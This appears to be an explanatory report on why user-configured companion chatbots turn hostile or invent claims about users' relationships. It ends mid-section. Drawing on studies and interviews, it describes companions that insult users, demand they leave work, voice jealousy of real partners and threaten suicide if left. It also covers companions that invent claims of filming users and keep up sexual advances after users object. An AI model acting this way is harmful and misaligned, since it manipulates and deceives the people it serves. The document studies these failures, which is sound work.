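# Failure modes of user-configured companion chatbots: hostile tone and invented claims about relationships

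## How a user's settings become a companion's replies

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that a person uses for an ongoing social relationship, such as friendship or romance. Most products let the user choose the chatbot's persona, which includes its name, temperament, past and role, such as friend, mentor or husband. The configuration is everything the user sets, including persona text, example dialogue, memory entries, tone controls and permissions. Some companions insult or belittle the people who configured them, or make unfounded accusations about partners and friends. The way the software uses the settings helps explain these failures.

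Estimates of how many people have such a companion depend mostly on the survey question. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), put the figure at 27% of US adults who use the internet. It counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Of that group, 9% had used one for romantic chat. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use no chatbot. In the same survey, 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, chart, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026).

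Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% of adults had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users. The 35% is hard to believe alongside the other surveys, because it would mean that most Americans who use any chatbot have also tried a companion app, yet only 8% of Elon's much broader group had recently used Character.AI, one of the best known. Some respondents were probably thinking of ChatGPT. The safer estimate for companionship in the ordinary sense is 4% of adults.

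Even in Elon's broad group, only 28% had told their chatbot how to treat them and only 16% had customised its personality. Those shares are roughly 8% and 4% of adult internet users.

### Three kinds of configurable companion

Replika, Character.AI, Nomi and Kindroid are dedicated apps, and configuring a companion on most of them is a bit like filling in a form. eSafety's *Nomi.AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, lists the choices on that app. The user picks a relationship, a backstory and key traits such as "affectionate" or "shy", which stay fixed after creation. The user can also turn on proactive messages, which the companion sends unprompted. Nomi's store listing also mentions "Shared Notes" that help shape the companion's identity, and Kindroid advertises similar controls, including "key memories".

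Replika advises users to write the backstory in the third person and in positive terms, such as "friendly" rather than "not unfriendly". The company says AI systems handle negatives badly, but offers no test results to support this. If it is right, writing that a character is "never cruel" would work less well than writing that the character is "kind".

People on Character.AI mostly talk to characters that other users have published. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, studied 2.1 million English-language greetings, the opening messages that set the scene. A creator can add a long description of up to 500 characters and a definition of up to 32,000, but only 33% of the bots had a long description and 4% a definition. For most of these bots, the persona therefore consists of a few lines of scene-setting, and the model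 fills in the rest. Recurring plots included toxic relationships and arranged marriages, and the greetings often cast the user as the less powerful party.

General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude become companions when a user gives them a persona. This may well be the most common route, given that 83% of Elon's group used ChatGPT. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 42,000 Reddit posts and comments, surveyed 43 people in such relationships and interviewed 13. Some of them wrote the personality into custom instructions, a settings box for standing requests. Many kept "memory documents" about the relationship in places like Google Docs, and copied everything to another company's model when the first one changed. Others preferred to discover a companion by talking to it, and felt uneasy about dictating its traits. None of the 13 had set out to start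 a romance, and neither had Vera, who appears in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026). Her customised Claude companion, Theodore, produced the self-description "possessive, protective, devoted".

A smaller group of users build the software around the model themselves. Rob, whom Tait also interviewed, wrote the platform for his companion Lani, and it uses several models at once. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected the code of twelve open-source projects, some for companions and some for assistants, and interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. Six of the ten had no programming experience beforehand. Such systems add long-term memory and a timer, or "heartbeat", that triggers the model when the user hasn't sent a message. In one project, dylan-heartbeat, the model has to output a particular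 marker to avoid messaging the user, and anything else it outputs goes straight to the user's phone.

### From settings to prompt

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The model keeps no information about a user between requests, so anything a companion seems to know about its own past or about the user has to be in the prompt, which is the text the software sends along with the latest message.

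In this invented example, a woman who shares a flat with Kate sets up a companion called Daniel. She writes that he is her boyfriend of two years, that he is sarcastic and protective, and that he can't stand her flatmate. She adds one exchange as example dialogue, in which she admits to burning the dinner and Daniel replies that the smoke alarm was always her harshest critic, then offers to order noodles. She also saves a memory record, a note that the software inserts into later prompts, about an argument with Kate over the rent, and she allows proactive messages. She writes nothing about jealousy or about what Kate says behind her back. One evening she types that Kate has gone out and left the washing-up again.

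The software now puts together a prompt along these lines, though the order varies between products:

| Part of the prompt | In Daniel's case | Who writes it | Can the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's instructions (the system prompt) | Stay in character, keep replies short, refuse certain content | The maker, or the user in a self-built system | Usually not |
| Persona text | Sarcastic, protective, boyfriend of two years, can't stand the flatmate | The user, or a stranger who published the character | Yes, if the user wrote it |
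| Example dialogue | The burnt dinner | The user, or a stranger who published the character | Yes, if the user wrote it |
| Memory records | The argument over the rent | The user, the model or both | Depends on the product |
| Recent conversation | The last stretch of chat | The user and the model | Yes, but not the point where the software cuts it off |
| New message | The washing-up | The user, or a timer if the companion writes first | Yes, unless a timer supplied it |

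*Character Design*, a manual page for the role-play program SillyTavern, explains this step well. Users write the character themselves, and the program sends the character's name, description, personality and scenario with every request. It includes example dialogue only while there is room, dropping it block by block as the conversation grows, unless the user forces it to stay. Room runs out because every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, which some older models had, a character definition of 1,000 tokens leaves space for about three exchanges. Newer models can take in far more text, so room runs out later, but under these rules the program would still drop the example dialogue. The word "sarcastic" would stay in all of Daniel's prompts, while the burnt dinner example, the only sign of how kindly she meant it, could drop out.

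The reply is then a draw from a probability distribution:

*p*(reply | instructions, persona, memory, history, message)

The bar means "given". Instructions are the maker's standing text. Persona covers both the character description and the example dialogue. Memory is whatever stored records the software has chosen to include, history is as much of the earlier conversation as fits, and message is what the user has just typed. Because the model works token by token, the probability of a whole reply is a product. If C stands for everything to the right of the bar, and *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ are the tokens of the reply in order, then

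*p*(reply | C) = *p*(*w*₁ | C) × *p*(*w*₂ | C, *w*₁) × *p*(*w*₃ | C, *w*₁, *w*₂) × …

The model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a reply that opens with a jibe is more likely to continue in that tone. The software then adds the reply to the conversation history, which helps shape the next one.

The *p* stands for the model, which users have very little control over unless they build their own system. A new model can change every reply even if the user's own text stays the same. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some interviewees told Lee and colleagues that the new model lacked the old one's humour and spontaneity. One survey respondent similarly complained that guardrails, the maker's restrictions on what a model may say, "changed his way of talking and the whole dynamic". Users can't see any of this in the chat window. Feng and colleagues point out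 that users can't tell from a familiar-sounding reply whether it rests on their own words or on something the system inferred.

Each reply is also sampled at random, so the same settings and message can produce a joke on one occasion and a sneer on the next. A user who tests Daniel with a few messages therefore learns only roughly how he will behave. If 1% of his replies were contemptuous, each independently of the others, the chance of at least one such reply in a day of 50 would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Over a week it would be about 97%. With these made-up figures, a companion could pass a short trial and still hurt someone within days.

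### What the user asked for and what arrived

Hostile tone covers insults, belittling, scolding, contempt and threats directed at the user. Whether a harsh reply counts as a fault depends partly on the configuration, and there are four ways to judge Daniel's answer about the washing-up.

- She requested harshness and got it. Daniel makes a dry remark about her gift for choosing flatmates.
- She requested harshness and got more than she asked for. Daniel replies that Kate walks all over her because she is pathetic. The settings asked for sarcasm, and this is contempt.
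- She requested harshness and didn't get it. Daniel is sorry to hear about the dishes and suggests a calm conversation about chores.
- She never requested harshness. She had written a gentle, patient Daniel, and the insult arrived anyway.

A bland Daniel doesn't harm her, but blandness belongs on the list because it is part of a trade-off. A maker that tones down harsh language for everyone will prevent some contempt but also weaken some sarcasm that users wanted.

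Excess is harder to tell apart from unrequested harshness than the list suggests. If Daniel demands to know who she is out with, that could be "protective" overdone or control she never asked for. The fairest test is probably whether the configuration names or shows that kind of behaviour. "Protective" doesn't name interrogation, and a user who wrote it may only have wanted someone on her side. But the test depends on the user having written the persona, and often someone else did. A person who opens a stranger's toxic-boyfriend character on Character.AI has asked for some unpleasantness without writing any of the persona. Lee and colleagues interviewed at least one person who had the companion write its own instructions.

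Users also sometimes welcome harshness they didn't request. A few participants in the same study counted being "called out" by their companion as a milestone in the relationship. Finding out whether a reply hurt requires asking the user, because the configuration shows only what the user requested.

### Fiction and factual claims

Daniel is a boyfriend the user made up, so much of what he says is false by design. If a reply mentions the time he and Kate fell out over a borrowed bicycle, it does the user no harm, because she gave him the grudge herself and knows the quarrel never happened.

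Now suppose the companion replies that Kate has been telling people the user is a nightmare to live with. This statement is about two real people and doesn't involve Daniel. It could be true, and the user might well confront Kate about it. But the user never told the companion anything like this, and the companion had no other source. This is an invented claim: a statement about the user's life or relationships that isn't based on anything the user said or on any other source. The definition depends on the basis for the statement, so the claim is still invented even if Kate later turns out to have said exactly that.

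Nothing in the wording separates the bicycle from the gossip, and the prompt helps little. The persona text puts a real flatmate into a fictional man's history, mixing a real argument over the rent with an invented two-year relationship. Unless the maker has added labels, the model receives both as plain text, and the formula has no term for whether a sentence about Kate is true. Proactive messages can mix fact and fiction further. According to eSafety, a companion on Nomi might "carry out an activity" while the user is away and then send a message about it. If Daniel reports that he was in town and saw Kate with the user's ex, the user can easily dismiss the trip to town but may find the part about Kate harder to dismiss.

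So the difference depends largely on how the user takes the statement, and people in these relationships often hold two attitudes at once. One builder Feng and colleagues interviewed said she knew that AI has no consciousness, but that hers still felt like "a being with a soul". Even a written disclaimer is weak evidence of the user's attitude. Two people Lee and colleagues interviewed had added a line to their instructions saying they knew the relationship was a simulation, but they did it to keep the guardrails from triggering.

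The understanding can also lapse even if no one changes the settings. Four of the 13 relationships in that study grew out of creative tasks such as writing and role-play. Daniel's author might write his persona text as a game in January and, without changing the text, ask him in June whether she should move out.

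## What users report: insults, control, jealousy and accusations

Daniel is fictional, but users of real companion chatbots have posted many conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, dismissed them or tried to control them. The largest study of such posts, *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), collected them from r/replika, the biggest online forum for users of the Replika app. Replika launched in 2017 and had more than 10 million users by 2023. App reviews and interviews provide some of the details missing from the posted screenshots, such as which settings the user had chosen and how the exchange felt.

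### Six years of Replika screenshots

The researchers downloaded everything public on the forum from March 2017 to March 2023, about 110,000 posts and 40,000 images. Most of the images were screenshots of chats. Software extracted the text and attributed messages on the left of the screen to Replika and those on the right to the user. This produced 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 people. Each excerpt was typically a few exchanges long and came with the post in which the person explained or reacted to it.

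Two researchers then read samples and listed the harmful behaviours in them. They started from existing catalogues of AI harms, but these deal mostly with outcomes such as financial loss and have no categories for manipulation, sexual harassment or infidelity. So they took categories from research on human relationships. The final list has 13 behaviours in six groups. One group, relational transgression, covers behaviour that breaks the stated or unstated rules of a relationship.

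The two researchers coded 2,000 excerpts by hand and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to code the other 33,390. They gave GPT-4o a definition and an example of each behaviour and had it return a category and a short reason. An excerpt counted as harmful if the user reported harm or expressed an emotion such as fear or anger. It also counted if the reply could plausibly have done damage, even if nobody was upset.

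To check the coding, the team used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of excerpts on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two human coders scored above 0.67 in every category on a set of 400 excerpts. GPT-4o scored 0.66 against the human coding of all 2,000. If two coders each label 23% of excerpts harmful, they would agree on roughly 65% by chance, and a kappa of 0.66 means that they agree on about 88%. The researchers also checked 30 of the model's harmful labels in each category, with a kappa of 0.75. That check could reveal false alarms but not harmful excerpts that the model had missed.

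GPT-4o probably labelled too many excerpts as harmful. The human coders found harm in 454 of their 2,000 excerpts, or 22.7%, while GPT-4o found it in 10,371 excerpts, or 29.3% of the full set. The 2,000 were a random sample, so a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. At the human coders' rate, the total would have been about 8,000.

Harassment and violence made up 34.3% of the harmful instances, and nearly half of that was sexual misconduct. Relational transgression followed at 25.9%, then false or misleading information (18.7%), verbal abuse and hate (9.4%), substance abuse and self-harm (7.4%) and privacy violations (4.1%). The published percentages are based on a slightly smaller total of 10,314 instances. Five of the 13 behaviours come closest to hostile tone and jealousy. The researchers paraphrased the examples to protect the people who posted them.

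| Behaviour | Example | Instances | Share of harmful instances | Share of all excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal abuse | A user asks what Replika has learned about them, and it answers "You're a failure" | 658 | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Disregard | A user says their daughter was bullied, and Replika remarks that it's Monday and time to get back to work | 1,358 | 13.2% | 3.8% |
| Control | Replika wants a user to leave work early "because you want to spend more time with me" | 639 | 6.2% | 1.8% |
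| Manipulation | A user can't afford a virtual necklace for Replika, and Replika asks for one anyway | 365 | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Infidelity | Replika tells a user that it has had sex with others and that it was "worth it" | 314 | 3.0% | 0.9% |

Some of the verbal abuse was very personal, for example "You can't even get a girlfriend". But the category also includes abuse aimed at other people, so the number of insults to users is somewhat below 658.

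Disregard is the largest of the five, and it covers different kinds of failure. One user wanted to talk about their feelings and got the reply "Nah, I'd rather not", which reads as a snub. The remark about Monday made the parent angry, but it looks more like a weak model failing to follow the conversation. That problem needs a different remedy from a model that produces contempt.

Zhang and colleagues separate control, where the chatbot openly asserts power over the user, from manipulation, where it influences the user's feelings less openly. They classify jealousy about a user's human relationships as manipulation, as a form of emotional blackmail. Their infidelity category covers cheating by the companion. They have no category for a companion that accuses the user of cheating, so the study can't show how common such accusations were.

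The scheme has no category for invented claims about partners, friends or family either. Its false information category covers facts about the world, such as whether the French Open is a golf tournament, and the chatbot's statements about itself. The closest match is under privacy violations, where users reported that Replika correctly referred to nicknames, clothes or daily routines they had never mentioned, which made them feel watched. At least some of these cases could be lucky guesses, since a model that comments on many people's clothes will sometimes be right, and users are much more likely to post about a correct guess on Reddit than a wrong one.

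The confessions of infidelity are also invented, although they are about the companion. Replika had no private life, so it could not have cheated on anyone. The user who was told that it had been "worth it" was still deeply hurt, and wrote, "My Replika cheated on me and she liked it". A story about a fictional character can evidently hurt someone who knows that the character is software, at least if the character is supposed to be their partner.

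### Who started it, and who asked for it

Zhang and colleagues also classified Replika's part in harmful exchanges into four roles, based on who began the exchange and how directly Replika took part. Replika is a *perpetrator* when it starts the harmful behaviour and carries it out, as with an unprompted insult. It is an *instigator* when it introduces something harmful and draws the user in. In one role-play scene, it arrived with two beers and a bottle of cocaine. It is a *facilitator* when the user starts the behaviour and Replika joins in or helps, as when a user wanted to drink heavily and it offered to assist. It is an *enabler* when it approves of what the user has started or lets it pass, as when a user talked about jumping off a building and it responded with enthusiasm.

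Replika would count as a perpetrator in most of the insults. But users chose where each screenshot began, so the screenshots may leave out whatever provoked the reply. Some users provoked Replika deliberately. In a popular game on the forum, people handed it a virtual knife or gun to see what it would do. In another case, Replika swore at a user who had just marked down one of its replies during a role-play session.

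The study also doesn't show how users had configured their companions, so it can't distinguish requested harshness from unrequested harshness. If Daniel's author posted a screenshot of him calling her pathetic, a coder would classify it as verbal abuse without knowing whether she had configured a sarcastic boyfriend or a gentle one. The study does show which kinds of harsh replies appeared on Replika and bothered people enough to post them.

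### Why 1.9% is not a rate

Verbal abuse made up 6.4% of the excerpts that the coders considered harmful, and 1.9% (658 out of 35,390) of everything people chose to share, harmful or not. Neither percentage measures an ordinary user's chance of being insulted on an ordinary day, because people don't share their chats at random.

Suppose people are *r* times as likely to post an exchange that contains verbal abuse as one that doesn't. Then

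odds of abuse in shared excerpts = *r* × odds of abuse in all exchanges

The 1.9% would correspond to a true rate of about one exchange in a thousand if abuse is so startling that people are 20 times as likely to post it as other exchanges, or nearly 4% if embarrassment makes them half as likely. Zhang and colleagues had no way to measure this ratio, *r*. It is probably well above 1, since people have little reason to screenshot a dull chat, but some humiliating exchanges surely stayed private. People who post on a forum about their companion are also unlikely to be typical users.

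The figures are also old. According to *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025), the company behind Replika began generating replies with GPT-2 in March 2020 and got early access to GPT-3 that June. By August 2021 it was running its own version of GPT-2, adjusted using user feedback. These models were far weaker than those behind companions in 2026, and in the early years the company relied partly on scripted lines. The counts are best read as a record of one app up to March 2023.

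### Settings that Replika ignored

Namvarpour and colleagues identified 800 complaints of sexual harassment by Replika among 35,105 negative Google Play Store reviews posted between 2017 and 2023. A language model had flagged 1,040 reviews, but human readers rejected 240 of them, another sign that language models can over-report harm when used to classify text.

In 177 of the 800 reviews, people described sexual advances that continued after they had objected. In 85, a safety measure had failed, and some of these failures involved the relationship setting. Replika let users choose a relationship such as friend, mentor, sibling or romantic partner, and charged for some of these options. One person had picked "brother" specifically to avoid advances and got them anyway. Another wanted a friend and received "romantic selfies" while upset about a boyfriend. These users clearly hadn't requested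 the behaviour, because the setting ruled it out.

Product changes also seem to have affected the number of complaints. Complaints peaked at 2.97% of monthly reviews in December 2022, when the company extended erotic selfies to male avatars, and fell after it restricted sexual features early the next year. This is a correlation in a period of heavy press coverage, but it is consistent with users reacting to the company's choices as well as to the model's random lapses.

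Some reviewers reported that Replika invented claims about them. It told one person that it had recorded a video of them during the chat and would send it later, and told others that it could see them through the camera. Namvarpour and colleagues think these claims were probably hallucinations, which are statements a model produces without basis. Several reviewers believed the claims, and a few concluded that real employees were typing the replies and spying on customers. The claims were probably easier to believe because phones have cameras.

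### Jealousy and threats in recent relationships

More recently, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. All had begun a romance with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25, and as a group they had used 14 different products. The researchers recruited through Reddit, Discord and RedNote, a Chinese social network, and wrote directly to some people who had posted about their relationships. After interviews of about an hour, 13 participants shared chat excerpts in response to prompts about moments such as a bedtime conversation.

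One interviewee, a 21-year-old woman, was in a relationship for several months with a user-generated character on Character.AI. The character came from a book she hadn't read, in which he has a mental illness. At first he seemed a gentleman, but later he told her things like "You look like an idiot" and "You're overreacting". When she mentioned that she was putting on a dress for a party, he told her to change because she would attract attention. She decided to end the relationship, and he replied that he would kill himself if she left. "That scared me a lot," she told the interviewers, even though she knew he wasn't a real person.

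Her case is hard to place among the four ways of judging a harsh reply. The character's creator may well have written it to be possessive, in which case the companion did roughly what its configuration called for. But she did not know what kind of character she was opening and had not asked to be insulted, so it seems sensible to treat the harshness as unrequested, even if the creator wanted it.

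Another 21-year-old on Character.AI told her companion about her real boyfriend. It answered: "Oh, why do you have another man?" She began calling him "my boy best friend", and the companion responded slightly better to that. When she travelled to his city, the companion sent notifications to her phone asking where she was and why she was with someone else. One said "I could be better". She called the behaviour masculine and protective and said she wasn't a big fan of it. She was one of the three participants who shared no chat excerpts, so this account relies on her memory. If her account is accurate, the companion's jealous messages led her to misdescribe her real relationship to avoid more of them.

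The most explicit accusation of infidelity came from a companion on the app Maoxiang. The user, who was 20, described a scene in which the companion was a professor giving a lecture and she was a student trying to follow it. He fixed on the male student sitting next to her and accused her of being unfaithful, and she had to explain herself over and over. The classmate seems to have existed only in the scene, but the accusation still spoiled what she was trying to do. She found him "completely unreasonable". He also kept asking whether she really loved him and wouldn't accept her answers.

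The same woman described a made-up claim that she enjoyed. While travelling alone, she sent her companion chatbot a photo of the place. It said there was a good Hunan restaurant nearby, which happened to be true, and she later found the restaurant. When she asked how it knew, it said it had eaten there on a business trip with colleagues. She knew it had made up the trip to suit its persona, but she felt less lonely anyway.

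She also liked that when she told her companion about a problem with her boyfriend, it would say that she was right and the boyfriend was wrong. Another participant, aged 23, wanted to go to a concert against her parents' wishes, and her companion suggested that they might not understand how much it meant to her. Both companions judged real people after hearing one side, though neither was hostile to its user. Because the judgement was flattering, the user had little reason to question it. Users are unlikely to mention such replies in complaints or bad reviews.

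The 23-year-old also argued with her companion on the app BIMOBIMO. He would angrily block her, and she had to win him back. The app limited free messages each day, and a quarrel used them up quickly, after which she had to pay. Chen and Hiniker class such behaviour under "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that exploit people's urge to look after a relationship. Her account can't show that anyone designed the quarrels to make users pay.

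These stories come from people who were willing to discuss a stigmatised relationship with researchers, and some of them had already written about it in public. They chose which parts of their chats to share. Chen and Hiniker don't give the persona text behind each companion, so we can't tell how much of the jealous boyfriend or the suspicious professor the user had written. The interviews do show that insults, restrictions and jealousy didn't disappear with the older Replika models. Such behaviour doesn't necessarily drive people away, since three of the four women whose companions insulted, accused or fought with them were still in the relationship.

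### How often ordinary users notice it

Surveys avoid some of the problems of forum posts because researchers choose whom to ask. In May 2026, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 US adults who use chatbots for social or personal purposes. Of these, 4% said their bot at times hurts their feelings, and 6% said it at times discourages them from talking to other people. After using AI, 17% often or sometimes felt judged, 16% felt worse and 14% felt insecure. Far more felt better (77%) or comforted (65%).

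The 4% is the closest available estimate of the rate for ordinary users, but it represents only about 40 people, and with sampling error alone the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 5%. It also measures hurt feelings, which is slightly different from measuring hostile tone. A chatbot can hurt someone's feelings with a fair comment on their essay, and a person who set up a rude character for fun may not be hurt by its insults. Few people in the group had customised a personality, so the figure is a weak guide to what happens to people who create a jealous boyfriend character and talk to it every night.

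Teenagers report discomfort much more often, though the question was broader. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that about one in three teenage users of AI companions had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) gives the figure as 34%, from a survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17. ScienceAlert notes that the incidents were infrequent. A sexual remark, an insult or an eerie reply could all cause discomfort, so the survey doesn't show how many of these teenagers experienced hostility.

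### What it does to people

There is plenty of evidence that hostile replies hurt users at the time. Zhang and colleagues quote users who swore back, expressed shock or felt betrayed. In one review that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, a user reported panic attacks and sleepless nights after Replika said it would chase them. In another, a user who had downloaded the app to cope with anxiety wrote that it had "traumatized" them and that they were crying as they typed. The woman whose companion threatened suicide told Chen and Hiniker that she was now afraid to try another AI relationship.

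Nobody assessed these people before or after, so their accounts can't show how long the distress lasted or how much of it was there already. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, a review of research on dependence on conversational AI, similarly states that interview studies clarify what an experience is like but don't estimate how common it is or prove that the AI caused the harm. Zhang and colleagues did not study the consequences for users, and many of the posts they collected contained no emotional reaction.

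People also react very differently to the same sort of tone. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of chatbot feedback styles, one participant was "startled" by a chatbot's "aggression", while another thought it was "more like a comedic routine than anything". Someone who has spent a year with a companion they love presumably has more at stake than a participant trying out a chatbot in a study. This is a guess, though, and an experiment that insulted such people to test it would be hard to justify.

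However, there is fairly good evidence that companions make some people less lonely, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) reports a series of studies on both single sessions and repeated use. One compared a companion with an AI assistant that showed no empathy, to find out whether feeling heard explains the benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The review also cites a study in which daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

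Studies of everyday use over longer periods are less encouraging. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one that studied Replika) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, and the difference was larger among people who used it intensively or told it more about themselves. The researchers acknowledge that unhappy people may simply be more likely to look for a companion.

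A follow-up, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), addresses part of that problem by accounting for how people felt at the start. The researchers questioned 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to stay that way, and sustained engagement was associated with lower well-being. Less time spent with other people in person accounted for most of the link. The effect was small. Use that was one standard deviation more intensive at the start predicted well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, through continued use. The researchers measured continued use and well-being at the same time, so feeling low may have kept people on the app.

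Randomised experiments are better evidence for the direction of causation. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), some participants gave up AI for 14 days and the others for one day. Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group (β = −0.099, *p* = 0.028). But participants gave up all AI, including for work, so the result isn't specific to companions. It is also compatible with the earlier experiments, because a chat can make someone feel better that evening but replace a phone call that would have helped more over a fortnight.

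Who the user is probably matters too. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found less loneliness among those who used AI for company, and the difference was larger for people with fewer human contacts. Among the users, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), an interview study of 30 people in romances with AI, argues that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a person brings to it, good or bad. Interviews can't prove this, but it would explain why the studies of loneliness disagree.

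None of this research compares people whose companion chatbots became hostile with similar people whose chatbots didn't. The average result could easily look good even if a few people were seriously harmed, for example if 96 people in 100 felt slightly less lonely and four felt humiliated. Whether hostile replies cause lasting harm is therefore an open question, and the studies of loneliness and well-being give little reason to assume that such harm is either common or negligible.

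The first Character.AI study came close to having the right data. Along with their survey answers, 237 participants donated 4,664 chat sessions. The researchers classified the sessions by topic, and found users seeking emotional support in 80.3% of them and "risky and dark roleplay" in 30.7%, but they didn't classify how the chatbot treated the user. Doing so, and then questioning the same people again some months later, including those who had quit, would be a much better test than anything published so far. In the follow-up study, 743 of the 1,182 users never answered the second survey, and anyone whose companion had frightened them off the app could easily have been among them.

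## How a persona description produces a hostile tone

Unlike screenshots and interviews, experiments can trace an insult to a companion's settings, because researchers choose the persona and compare its replies with those of another persona or of none. Researchers have found that a few words of persona text can make a model much nastier, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and on the company that runs it.

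### From an adjective to a character

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of web pages, books and other writing. Possessive boyfriends appear often in this text, including in romance novels, fan fiction and forum posts asking for advice. They usually also check their partner's phone, dislike their partner's friends and want to know who else will be at an event. To predict such text well, the model has to learn that these traits occur together, so the single word "possessive" in a persona makes the others more likely too.

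Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe a theory along these lines, the Persona Selection Model. It holds that pretraining produces a model that can simulate many different characters, and that later training brings out one of them, the helpful assistant. Persona text would then bring out a different one. But a few adjectives fit many characters, so the reply is better thought of as a weighted average over character types:

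*p*(reply | persona) = Σₖ *p*(*k* | persona) × *p*(reply | *k*)

Here *k* is a type of character, *p*(*k* | persona) is the weight the persona text gives that type, and *p*(reply | *k*) is the chance that such a character would give this reply. Real models don't contain a tidy list of types, but the simplification shows why small edits matter.

The user who wrote Daniel's persona description called him sarcastic and protective. Suppose that only three types of boyfriend fit this description, and that she tells him she is going out tonight with some people from work. The percentages in this example are made up.

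| Type of character | Chance of an accusation or insult | Weight with "sarcastic, protective" | Weight with "sarcastic, possessive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affectionate tease | 1% | 80% | 45% |
| Jealous partner | 40% | 15% | 50% |
| Contemptuous bully | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| **Overall chance of an accusation or insult** | | **about 10%** | **about 23%** |

Changing one word in the description more than doubles the risk of accusations, although neither version mentions them. Even with the original wording, nearly all the risk comes from two types of boyfriend the user never had in mind, the jealous partner and the bully. Her example dialogue about the burnt dinner would help, because it fits the affectionate tease much better than the other types. If the software later drops the dialogue to save room, some of the probability shifts back to the jealous partner and the bully.

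The word "sarcastic" is itself a risk. People who enjoy someone's humour tend to call it dry or witty, while "sarcastic" is often a complaint. If the training text uses these words the same way, "sarcastic" will make the model more likely to play a character who jokes at someone's expense, and the only people Daniel can joke about are the user and Kate.

The characters also come with typical plots. A story with a jealous boyfriend usually includes a rival or a suspicious night out. The user only meant to tell Daniel about her evening, but a message about drinks with colleagues looks a lot like the start of such a scene, and the obvious next step is for him to interrogate her.

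Role-play prompts often add an instruction to stick to the persona. In the test conversations of *CompanionSafe* (2026), a project on the safety of AI companions, the model receives a card with the character's name, description and personality, and an instruction to maintain these along with the relationship and speaking style. The instruction is reasonable because a companion needs a consistent personality, but it can also preserve traits that the model added to fill gaps in the description. A shorter description leaves more to fill in. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023) describes an early app on which creators chose keywords such as "bubbly" or "intelligent" to shape a persona's replies.

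### Names bring traits with them

A well-known name can replace a long persona description. If a character comes from a popular novel, the training text may include the book, along with reviews, summaries and fan fiction, and the model will tend to reproduce the character's temperament from those texts. The same applies if the user hasn't read the book, because the prompt contains nothing about what she knows. The training text may explain why the book character on Character.AI turned insulting, unless its creator wrote the cruelty into the description.

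There is evidence, though old, that a name alone can make a chatbot hostile. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) tested 90 personas, most of them historical figures, on gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, in March 2023. The researchers told the model only to speak exactly like the person named, then asked for comments, usually negative ones, about more than 120 subjects such as countries, religions and professions. They collected five replies for each combination and scored them with Perspective API, which rates toxicity from 0 to 1. Replies averaged 0.40 for dictators and 0.15 for businesspeople. The model was about three times as toxic when given the name of the boxer Muhammad Ali as it was with no persona. The instruction contained no adjectives, so the differences must come from what the model had learned about the names.

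Short descriptions had an even larger effect. The score was 0.11 with no persona, 0.06 for "a good person" and 0.62 for "a bad person". The "bad person" persona also made the model refuse less often. It complied with 96% of requests for something toxic, compared with 13% without a persona.

These numbers overstate what a companion's user would have seen. The main test asked the model for something bad and used the score of the most toxic of five replies. The abuse was mostly about groups of people, not the person typing. In a separate test, the model continued unfinished sentences, and "a bad person" scored 0.42, compared with 0.09 with no persona. Some of those sentences were already unpleasant, but the request for something bad doesn't explain the whole effect. The model is several generations out of date, so the study is best read as proof that persona text could make replies toxic, not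 as a guide to how often this happens in 2026.

### Finding rudeness inside the model

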